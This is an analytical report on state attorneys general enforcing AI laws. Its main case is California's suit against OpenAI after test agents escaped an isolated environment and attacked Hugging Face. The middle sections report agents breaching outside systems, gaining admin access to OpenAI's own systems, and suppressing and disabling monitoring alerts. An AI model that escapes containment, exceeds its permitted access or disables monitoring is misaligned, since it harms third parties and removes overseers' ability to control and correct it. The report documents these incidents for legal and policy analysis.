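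| November 2026 | Sued with 21 other attorneys general over a federal housing rule | Federal government | Appeal pending |

FOX6's *Judge dismisses Comey, James indictments after finding that prosecutor was illegally appointed* describes the Treasury suit, and Axios' *Spotlight on New York* (2026) reports the Instacart investigation. James announced the housing suit in *Here’s What My Office Did This Week* (2026), writing that the rule put more than 78,000 people at risk of losing their homes.

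A web search found no count of James's own suits before and after the indictment. Two counts covering all states together, one from an advocacy group and one from the press, imply roughly six multistate suits a month against the administration in both periods. The counts may use different rules, but they are consistent with James continuing to sue after the indictment.

Even an exact count of suits would leave large gaps. The pressure on James began with the April 2025 referral, so comparing the months before and after the October indictment misses its start. Only the first three months of Trump's second term came before the referral, which is too short a baseline. A rising number of suits could mean that the administration gave states more to sue over, and James might have filed even more without the indictment. Inquiries she quietly dropped would not appear in any list.

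Most of the suits against the federal government were also joint. When 22 attorneys general sue together, no single one stands out as a target for retaliation. James would bring a RAISE Act case alone, so any federal response would fall on her. Her solo suit over Zelle is a closer comparison because she brought it while the FBI was investigating her, but the White House had no obvious stake in protecting a payment network.

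The indictment may even have helped James politically. She campaigned in 2026 on resisting federal cuts and immigration crackdowns, and WAMC's *New York Attorney General James wins reelection to third term* reported that she had 60.2% of the vote with 86% counted. Her comfortable win despite the indictment should reassure other Democrats in strongly Democratic states. It doesn't show that voters rewarded her defiance, because Democrats did well across the country that year.

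Elected attorneys general gain the most politically from defiance when their opponent is Trump. A suit against an AI company for missing a reporting deadline would bring that benefit only if the White House took the company's side.

### What James has announced about the RAISE Act

On 17 November 2026, two weeks after the election, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will run it, and the office is still building her team, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). The unit will be part of that division, work with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, and give technical help to other investigations in the office.

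The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes the unit as apparently the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI. Whether it was the first depends on how one classifies Bonta's older AI oversight program. James has at least assigned RAISE Act enforcement to a named group before the law takes effect, which neither Texas nor California appears to have done for its own law.

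In September 2026 James's office also issued an alert urging workers in the AI industry to report "information about dangerous and potentially illegal activity". The alert helps make up for the RAISE Act's lack of a whistleblower section, but it gives workers no new legal protection.

The unit has many other responsibilities. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) lists New York laws on data security, companion chatbots, AI-made intimate images and undisclosed artificial performers in advertisements, along with a ban on unsafe chatbot features for children from June 2027. James's summary of the launch in *Here’s What My Office Did This Week* (2026) mentioned privacy, scams, cybersecurity and online safety but not the RAISE Act. Those subjects will bring in complaints from ordinary New Yorkers, as chatbot cases have elsewhere,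 and a small team could easily spend its first year on them.

The announcement was bold for an official whose indictment an appeals court could still revive, and it is the best evidence that the prosecution hasn't made her avoid AI enforcement. However, she risked little by creating a unit, which doesn't require suing anyone. A case against OpenAI would not be a hard test of her willingness to enforce AI laws either, because Republican attorneys general are already suing that company. James would take a much greater risk by acting against Musk's xAI, if it broke the RAISE Act, because the Justice Department has already taken xAI's side against Colorado and Minnesota.

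## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. Florida and Iowa had already complained about OpenAI's agents in suits mainly about ChatGPT, but Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, based his whole case on the agents. He alleged a public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law. Neither the caption nor the press accounts mention a claim under SB 53, although that law had been in force since before the attack and only Bonta's office can seek its penalties.

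### From the attack to the lawsuit

In July OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that should have isolated them. Hundreds of agents running on the models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, discussed it on national television on 2 August.

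Republican attorneys general were the first to respond publicly. On 3 August Brenna Bird of Iowa and fourteen others demanded information from OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and Montana's led an inquiry with other states. None of these states has a frontier AI law, so the officials relied on general powers. Iowa and Montana both sued OpenAI in October, mainly over ChatGPT.

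Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of a Politico report. He also said he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. SB 53 isn't on that list, though the newsletter's list may be incomplete.

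Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and announced it the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). In the later complaint, Bonta's lawyers referred to "subpoenas", so the office may have served at least one more without announcing it, even in this well-publicised inquiry.

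Voters re-elected Bonta on 3 November, and he sued OpenAI thirteen days later. The California Attorney General's Office announced the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Bonta promoted it again in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, writing that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

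### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC, and leaves room to add up to 100 others. Florida named more defendants in June, when it sued five OpenAI entities and chief executive Sam Altman on ten counts, according to PPC Land.

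The state's central allegation is that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in an environment it had not properly secured or monitored. OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but omits or removes some of them during experiments. The state claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. At the time, it was assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

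OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). These are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. Bonta blurred the difference when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Some of the 80 may have been brief and harmless, but nobody outside the company can tell because, the state says, OpenAI won't describe them.

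The complaint alleges that agents entered software repositories, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. International Business Times UK reported that the agents accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems and obtained administrator-level access to critical parts of them.

Bonta added two events from the autumn. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These events matter legally because a court normally orders a company to change its conduct only if the conduct is continuing or likely to recur. Without them, OpenAI could more easily argue that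 it had fixed the problem in July.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the company responded with little more than public material, blog posts that the state called "self-serving", and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times reported that Bonta's office said its "detailed questions" remained unanswered. According to NPR, the state also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

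### The two claims and what they could win

Under the Unfair Competition Law, California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. To prove the deception claim, which is the more familiar one, the state has to compare OpenAI's assurances with its conduct and show that the public was likely to be deceived. The description of the second claim suggests that it treats the break-ins as "unlawful" conduct, probably under computer-crime law. If so, OpenAI can respond that California's main computer-crime statute punishes people who *knowingly* enter a system without permission, and that no one at the company told the agents to do so.

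The nuisance claim depends on weighing costs and benefits. A nuisance must interfere substantially and unreasonably with a right the public shares. Bonta argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could reply that companies have to test dangerous abilities in order to control them, and that testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it has been trained to refuse every hacking request. The state's better answer is that it objects to poor isolation and monitoring, and that OpenAI could have run the same tests safely.

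Another problem is that the known targets are particular organisations, most of which could sue for themselves, while the wider public has so far faced only a risk. California's lawyers respond that a future loss of control could endanger almost anything that depends on a computer. They have some support from the state's lead-paint litigation, in which an appeals court in 2017 upheld liability against paint makers because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. That may be why Bonta's lawyers stress that OpenAI acted "knowingly". But the paint had made a very large number of homes unsafe to live in, and nothing comparable has happened here.

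Bonta wants an order to end the nuisance and injunctions that would force OpenAI to change its practices. He also seeks the return of money, civil penalties and OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, a quarter of the $10,000 per violation that Florida can seek. A 2023 California law, AB 1366, lets the attorney general recover profits from misconduct in consumer cases, and those profits could be the largest sum at stake.

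Bonta also supervises the OpenAI Foundation's charitable assets, so any penalty the Foundation paid would reduce money his office is supposed to protect. That gives him a reason to care more about the injunction than the fine, at least against the nonprofit.

### "Singled out"

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents act against instructions. When Bonta's office served the subpoena, Pusateri had said that OpenAI would provide information about the incident and its response. That statement is compatible with the state's complaint about stonewalling, because the company could have shared information about the Hugging Face attack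 while withholding details of the other cases.

Pusateri is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and NPR says Meta reported a similar discovery. According to CyberScoop, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If most of the industry monitors its tests this way, a judge may find it harder to call OpenAI's practices unreasonable.

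Other companies' behaviour is a weak defence by itself. In California, a defendant that claims discriminatory enforcement generally has to prove that officials deliberately singled it out on an improper ground. Bonta can offer several proper reasons for starting with OpenAI. Its attack was larger than any known attack involving the other companies, it failed to notice the attack until the victim called, and it allegedly refused to answer questions afterwards. The figure of 80 helps him less, because the public doesn't know the equivalent figures for Anthropic or Meta. OpenAI may have lost control more often, or it may have run more agents or searched its records more thoroughly.

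Anthropic and Meta are also based in California, so a wish to protect local companies can't explain why Bonta sued only OpenAI. No evidence connects his decision to the campaign money that OpenAI's president and Anthropic have given to opposing sides. There may also be undisclosed inquiries into Anthropic and Meta, and Bonta said in September that he was watching the whole industry.

The suit could make companies less willing to disclose incidents. The state drew heavily on reports that OpenAI had published voluntarily, and the company's admission about the 80 cases became the most quoted line of the complaint. Lawyers for other developers may therefore advise them to publish less. Bonta sued over OpenAI's silence as well as the incidents, which gives companies some reason to disclose, but only if he is already investigating them.

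### Why the older laws

Bonta's lawyers cited two statutes in the caption, the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public officials to abate nuisances. Accounts of the case list only those two claims and only the $2,500 penalties. A separate SB 53 claim would normally appear in both the caption and the accounts, so the suit almost certainly doesn't contain one. The state may still cite a breach of SB 53 to show that a practice was "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law, but it doesn't make that argument in the complaint's introduction.

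A year earlier, Cease and other lawyers had expected Bonta's office to focus more on enforcing California's recent AI laws, and in February Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex might become SB 53's first test. Bonta hasn't publicly explained why he left SB 53 out of this case, and a web search found no published comment from a lawyer on his decision. Any account of his reasons is therefore an inference from the statutes and the allegations.

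The clearest advantage of the older laws is that they allow injunctions. If California won under SB 53, OpenAI could pay the penalty and continue testing as before. A judge who found a nuisance could order specific isolation and monitoring measures, and could punish the company for contempt if it disobeyed.

SB 53 is also a poor fit for part of what happened, because it doesn't prohibit careless testing as such. Each of the main allegations corresponds to an SB 53 duty imperfectly or not at all:

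| Allegation | Closest duty in SB 53 | Obstacle for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Testing without adequate isolation and monitoring | Follow the published framework | OpenAI must have promised those safeguards in the framework itself |
| Assurances of strict control over tests | Make no misleading statement about catastrophic risk | The statement must concern a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and good faith is a defence |
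| Agents suppressed monitoring alerts | Report a model that deceives its developer to evade controls | The episode must show materially greater catastrophic risk |
| Attacks on other organisations | Report a loss of control that causes death or injury | No account of the attacks mentions an injury |
| Refusal to answer investigators | None | SB 53 doesn't cover it |

The first row contains the most promising SB 53 claim. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to the language of a framework violation. The policies most likely at issue are two Preparedness Framework commitments that OpenAI's critics had already raised, on misalignment safeguards and on halting development of a Critical model. But breaking an internal policy that never appeared in the published framework wouldn't count as a framework violation, and the state says it hasn't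 received the records that could show which promises OpenAI broke.

The difference in penalties doesn't clearly favour either law. California would need 400 violations by one defendant under the Unfair Competition Law to match a single $1 million penalty under SB 53, or 200 if the court fined both defendants for each. How a judge would count them is uncertain, so the possible totals vary enormously. In this comparison, the number of Californians who saw a misleading promise is an assumption for illustration:

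| What counts as a violation | Number | Unfair Competition Law maximum, both defendants | SB 53 maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each admitted loss of control | 80 | $400,000 | $80 million, if each broke the published framework |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million | $1 million, if the attack was one violation |
| Each Californian who saw a misleading safety promise | 1 million | $5 billion | $1 million for each promise |

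If the court counted incidents, SB 53 would allow penalties 200 times as large as the older law would. The older law would allow larger penalties if the court instead counted the people OpenAI misled, but only if the company's promises about testing had reached many people.

None of this explains why Bonta didn't add an SB 53 claim to the other two. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law can ordinarily be added to those under other laws, so he could have asked for both. One likely reason is that the claim would have caused more trouble than it was worth. OpenAI would probably have challenged SB 53 on First Amendment grounds, in a case that otherwise depends mainly on the company's conduct and voluntary statements. The Ninth Circuit was due to hear xAI's challenge to another California AI disclosure law two days after Bonta filed. An SB 53 claim would also have given the Justice Department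 a state AI law to oppose.

The First Amendment risk was smaller here than in some other possible SB 53 cases, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework predates the law. Missing evidence and habit may each have mattered as much as that risk. The complaint lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta and no private firm. The eight are led by Nicklas Akers, who heads the office's consumer protection work. Lawyers who have spent years suing under the Unfair Competition Law would have chosen it first even if SB 53 had carried no special risk.

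### How well the theories predicted it

Bonta's office made no visible response to the Midas Project's complaints about missing safeguards and risk tiers, but it opened a formal investigation of OpenAI over an attack that had been national news for weeks. Public attention would predict this difference, but so would severity, because the attack was much more serious than either omission. A better test will come if the office learns the details of the other 80 incidents and finds a serious one that reporters missed.

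Bonta also presented the case as the research on ambitious officials would predict. At his press conference he said, "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple", and told companies not to build or test dangerous things without safeguards. That rule is much easier to explain than a breach of a company's own framework. No California AI statute contains a rule quite that simple, and nuisance law comes closest to it.

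The electoral theory explains the timing less well, because Bonta should have filed the suit before 3 November if he wanted it to win votes. He did take the quicker and easier steps before the vote, announcing the investigation about two months ahead and the subpoena about a month ahead. Those announcements brought publicity at little risk, but investigations normally proceed in this order, so these steps would have come first even without an election.

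The timing of the subpoena could explain why Bonta waited until after the vote to sue. He served it on 30 September, and large companies typically take weeks to respond, so his lawyers couldn't have known until some time in October that they would get little. The complaint also refers to OpenAI's research report from early November and its "recent" admission about the 80 incidents, so Bonta couldn't have filed the same complaint in October, though he could have filed a thinner one. He may also have feared the AI industry's campaign spending, but no report has shown AI companies spending money for or against him, and he had already made himself OpenAI's opponent by announcing the investigation.

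Bonta also moved quickly by the standards of such cases, suing 118 days after OpenAI announced the attack. His office's review of OpenAI's restructuring took a year and a half, and Texas waited more than ten years to sue Facebook over face recognition. Bonta has now won the second of the two terms that California allows, so any electoral motive for continuing the case would have to involve another office.

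Party made little difference to whether officials investigated, as research on corporate cases would suggest, but it mattered more to how they responded. Fifteen Republicans wrote to OpenAI together, while Bonta acted alone and went furthest in pursuing the attack itself. OpenAI is in his state, and the 2025 agreement on its restructuring already gave his office regular meetings with its managers. Apart from Illinois's recently enacted law, California's was the only frontier AI law then in force with penalties available. Bonta nevertheless chose the same kind of general claims as attorneys general who had no such law.

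The lawsuit fits worst with the idea that attorneys general protect local companies. In September 2025 Bonta told Bloomberg News that he was "encouraged" by a conversation with Altman and by what OpenAI had done since a lawsuit blamed ChatGPT for a teenager's suicide. Fourteen months later he asked a court to control how the company develops its models. OpenAI's importance to the state may still have affected the details of the complaint. Unlike Florida, Bonta didn't name Altman as a defendant, and he praised AI's potential for science, the economy and cybersecurity in the introduction. Both choices are common in litigation, so they are only slight evidence of deference.

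### The case in court

International Business Times UK noted that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law, and later coverage through 23 November reported no new step in the case. A defendant in California generally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's first filing wasn't due before mid-December. OpenAI will probably begin with a demurrer, a request to dismiss claims that would fail even if the alleged facts were true. The nuisance claim is the more vulnerable of the two because it extends an old doctrine to a mostly future risk.

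The lawsuit gives Bonta a stronger way to get the records he says OpenAI withheld, since a judge can now order the company to produce them and penalise it for refusing. It also gives him a chance to reconsider suing under SB 53. California lets a plaintiff amend a complaint once without the court's permission early in a case, and judges usually allow later amendments. If the one-year limit on penalty claims applies to SB 53, he would have until about July 2027 to add a claim over the Hugging Face attack. By then the Ninth Circuit may have decided xAI's appeal, and his lawyers may know which of OpenAI's published promises the company broke.

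## What happens to cases when the office changes hands

Bonta will still be California's attorney general when OpenAI answers his lawsuit, and James will be in office when the RAISE Act takes effect. Elsewhere, several officials who acted against AI companies are about to leave. Three of the states suing OpenAI will have a new attorney general from the other party in January. Those handovers will test how much a case depends on the attorney general who brought it.

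### The November 2026 results

Bonta won about 63.7% of the vote against 36.2% for Michael Gates, a Republican former prosecutor, according to IBTimes UK's *Filipino American Rob Bonta Wins California AG Race* (2026). California's secretary of state is due to certify the count by 11 December. In New York, WAMC reported that James's Republican opponent, the former federal prosecutor Saritha Komatireddy, had 39.8% with 86% of the votes counted.

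AI enforcement doesn't seem to have been an issue in either race. Gates promised to support local governments, manage money more efficiently and put more of it into local police, according to the Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026). Accounts of the two campaigns mention no position on AI from Gates or Komatireddy. Bonta ran largely on his fights with Trump. On 15 October, 21 months into the second Trump administration, he announced his hundredth lawsuit against it. California filed 123 during the whole of the first. His win is therefore weak evidence of what voters want done about frontier developers.

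Bonta can stay until January 2031, when California's term limit will force him out. James's third term runs to the end of 2030, and she could then seek a fourth. If Bonta left sooner, Governor Becerra would choose a replacement for the legislature to confirm. If James did, the New York legislature would fill the vacancy itself. She could lose her office if the Justice Department revived its case against her and won a conviction.

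### The states that will change

Democrats took the attorney general's office from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to KBIA's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026). Iowa, Kansas and Texas are suing OpenAI.

| State | Action against AI companies | Outgoing | Incoming | Stated priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Suit against OpenAI; investigations of Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio | Ken Paxton (R) | Nathan Johnson (D) | Consumer protection, antitrust, child support |
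| Iowa | Suit against OpenAI; led fifteen states' demand for information about the Hugging Face attack | Brenna Bird (R) | Nate Willems (D) | Rebuilding the consumer protection division, wage theft, pollution |
| Kansas | Suit against OpenAI | Kris Kobach (R) | Chris Mann (D) | Consumer fraud, fentanyl, help for small police forces |

Alabama, which subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, will also have a new attorney general, because Steve Marshall had reached the state's two-term limit. Republicans kept that office. Georgia and Ohio haven't sued OpenAI, though they may belong to the 42-state coalition that New York leads.

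Delaware, which shares oversight of OpenAI with California, also elected an attorney general. According to the unofficial results in Arnold (2026), *State AG Race Wins Set To Give Dems Control Of Most Offices*, Democrats kept every attorney general's office they held. The winner in Delaware will therefore be from the same party as Kathy Jennings, who negotiated the state's terms with OpenAI.

None of the three incoming Democrats has said he will drop the OpenAI case, and their priorities suggest they will keep it. Mann named consumer fraud as a major priority and said it had cost Kansans $30 million in the first half of the year, according to KCUR's *Democrat Chris Mann builds lead in Kansas Attorney General race* (2026). Kobach had sued OpenAI under the state's consumer law. Johnson, who worked on data privacy and AI as a state senator, thinks Paxton neglected consumer protection, according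 to CBS News' *From "Dragon Ball Z" composer to Texas attorney general*. A Democrat, Kris Mayes of Arizona, was also among the first to bring the suits, which makes it harder for a successor to treat them as Republican projects.

Willems may not want to finish his opponent's signature case, though. Bird promoted the OpenAI suit in the last week of her campaign, as Iowa Public Radio's *Election Results* (2026) reported. Willems also has a wage enforcement unit to set up and says he will need more money to rebuild the office. KBIA expects local businesses, including multinational corporations, to put pressure on the new attorneys general. In Texas, these could include the companies building data centres for OpenAI in Abilene.

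A successor can also keep a lawsuit but narrow it. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Iowa and Nebraska cite OpenAI's rogue agents as well as the harm to children. Willems campaigned on everyday consumer protection, so if he drops any claims, they will probably be the ones about agents, which are closest to SB 53.

### Handovers in earlier technology cases

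Twenty states and the District of Columbia joined the federal government in suing Microsoft in May 1998. The trial opened that October. In January 1999, while it was under way, Democrats replaced Republicans as attorney general in the two largest plaintiff states. Eliot Spitzer succeeded Dennis Vacco in New York, and Bill Lockyer succeeded Dan Lungren in California. Both continued the case. South Carolina was the only state that had withdrawn by then, and it did so under the same attorney general who had joined the suit.

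The handover at the federal level mattered more. The Clinton administration won an order to break up Microsoft, and an appeals court threw the order out in June 2001. The Bush administration's lawyers then gave up on a breakup and settled that November. The appeals court had already made a breakup much harder to get, so the change of president does not fully explain the decision. The settlement split the states. Spitzer signed it and Lockyer refused, although they belonged to the same party and had inherited the case in the same month. Inheriting the case evidently did little to commit either of them to a particular outcome.

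The resulting court orders were due to expire in 2007, but the judge extended them and they ended in May 2011. By then, California and New York were each on their third attorney general since the settlement.

The states' antitrust case against Google over internet search, filed in December 2020, is a closer match to the present situation because it includes some of the same states. In January 2023 the attorney general's office changed parties in both Iowa, where Bird succeeded the Democrat Tom Miller, and Arizona, where Mayes succeeded the Republican Mark Brnovich. Both states stayed in the case, which went to trial that autumn. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Iowa's part now passes to Willems, its third attorney general since the filing. Phil Weiser of Colorado, whose office led the states, also leaves in January.

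New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, sued the cable company Charter in February 2017, alleging that it had promised internet speeds it knew it couldn't deliver. He resigned suddenly in May 2018 after several women accused him of physical abuse. The legislature replaced him with Barbara Underwood, who had run the office's appeals for more than a decade, and she settled the case that December for $174.2 million. The claim was much like the ones now facing OpenAI, since it depended on comparing what a company told customers with what its own engineers knew.

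These are all large, well-known suits that were far advanced or had many partners when the office changed hands. They are well documented for that reason, which biases the sample toward cases that survived. A small case that a new attorney general let lapse would have left much less of a record.

The opposite happened in Texas. Since the election, Paxton's office has dropped nearly two dozen suits, including ones against a Muslim civil rights group, a Latino voting group and a Catholic charity that helps migrants. Johnson says Paxton's staff wanted to avoid the spectacle of a new attorney general throwing the cases out (Gilmer Mirror, *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he’ll scrutinize Paxton’s tenure*, 2026). Paxton probably sued OpenAI in the same weeks. He seems to have expected that case to continue after he left office, or at least not to embarrass him if it didn't.

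### What carries over

A lawsuit that has already been filed continues almost automatically when a new attorney general takes office. The plaintiff is the state (in California, "the People"), so the court only has to change the name of the official representing it. The company's deadlines keep running, and the state's demands for documents stay in force. To end the case, the new attorney general has to file something, usually in public, and then explain the decision to reporters. If the new attorney general does nothing, the case continues at least until the next deadline.

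Court orders and signed settlements still bind a company after a new attorney general takes office. Meta's 2024 settlement with Paxton requires it to pay Texas over five years, so the payments should continue through most of Johnson's first term. OpenAI's agreement with California, including its quarterly meetings, would also still apply after Bonta leaves office. A successor can, however, change how closely the office checks that a company is complying.

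Career staff know the details of a case. California's government lawyers mostly have civil service protection, so the team behind the OpenAI suit could stay on under a new attorney general. A new attorney general in New York can replace the office's lawyers much more freely. Staff can also choose to leave. Johnson told the radio programme Texas Standard that Paxton's way of running the office had "chased out a lot of good people", and that rebuilding the office was the most important thing he could do, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas’ new attorney general wants to focus on consumer protection* (2026).

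A case is harder to end when other states are partners in it. If Iowa had left the Google case in 2023, the other states would have continued, and Bird would have given up her state's share of any result. The OpenAI suits have a weaker form of this protection. If Kansas withdrew, its own case would end, but the shared outside lawyers would keep working for the other states. Losing a large partner can still hurt the remaining states. James Tierney, the former Maine attorney general, told KBIA that other Republican offices don't have as many lawyers as Texas brought to their joint work.

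Outside lawyers who work for a share of the recovery have a financial reason to keep a case going. A new attorney general can normally fire them, but may owe them for work already done and would have to find staff to take over the case. Johnson campaigned against corruption and hasn't ruled out investigating how Paxton ran the office, so Paxton's contracts with private firms are an obvious place for him to look.

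### What does not

The staff will presumably brief a new attorney general on any unannounced inquiries, which he or she can then close without anyone outside the office noticing. An announced inquiry is more likely to survive the change. In New York, Eric Schneiderman's investigation of what Exxon Mobil had told investors about climate change became public in 2015. His successor, Barbara Underwood, sued the company in 2018, and her successor, Letitia James, took the case to trial in 2019 and lost.

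Letters are even weaker. Bird's demand for information about the Hugging Face attack had no legal force, and Willems has no duty to pursue the answers. If Willems doesn't, one of the other fourteen states would have to take over.

Priorities change on a new attorney general's first day, or sooner. According to KETR's *Texas Republicans built the attorney general’s office into a conservative machine* (2026), Johnson has already said that he won't enforce a Texas law on which bathrooms transgender people may use and won't defend before the US Supreme Court a law that puts the Ten Commandments in classrooms. Both laws stay on the books. A California attorney general who disliked SB 53 could likewise announce in an interview that they won't seek its penalties.

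Informal understandings are the least durable. Suppose a lawyer in Bonta's office told a developer by phone that its reading of its own framework seemed reasonable. Courts rarely hold a state to such an assurance, and a successor might never hear of it. A company that wants lasting protection needs a signed settlement with a release. A signed agreement to extend a filing deadline also remains in force, which benefits the state.

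### What a later enforcer would inherit

If Bonta and James serve their full terms, SB 53 will have been in force for five years and the RAISE Act for four before anyone else can enforce them. A successor's first problem would be time limits. These are the general ones, which courts haven't yet applied to either AI law:

| Law | Time to sue | Oldest breach open to a successor in January 2031 |
|---|---|---|
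| SB 53 | One year | January 2030 |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Four years | January 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Three years | January 2028 |
| New York's section 63(12) | Six years | January 2025 |

A new attorney general of California who wanted to punish earlier breaches would find that nearly all the SB 53 claims had expired. The evidence would last longer, because a developer that redacts a published document must keep the original for five years. In early 2031 a company might still hold an unredacted 2027 framework proving a breach that the state could penalise only under the older consumer law. A new attorney general of New York would be better placed to punish earlier breaches.

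Enforcement staff are more secure in California than in New York. California's legislature was asked for eight permanent SB 53 positions. These would remain after Bonta leaves unless a later budget cut them, though his successor could give those lawyers other work. James set up the ASSET Unit herself, so the next attorney general could close it. The incident reports would survive in both states because they are held by agencies that the attorney general doesn't run.

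A successor would also inherit any court rulings made by then. If Bonta or James had won a first case, the next attorney general could point to a precedent and a company that had already paid. If they had lost on First Amendment grounds, there might be little left to enforce. If neither had ever sued, the laws would still be valid, since American courts don't generally treat disuse as repeal. Meta, for example, paid under a Texas law that had gone unused for two decades.
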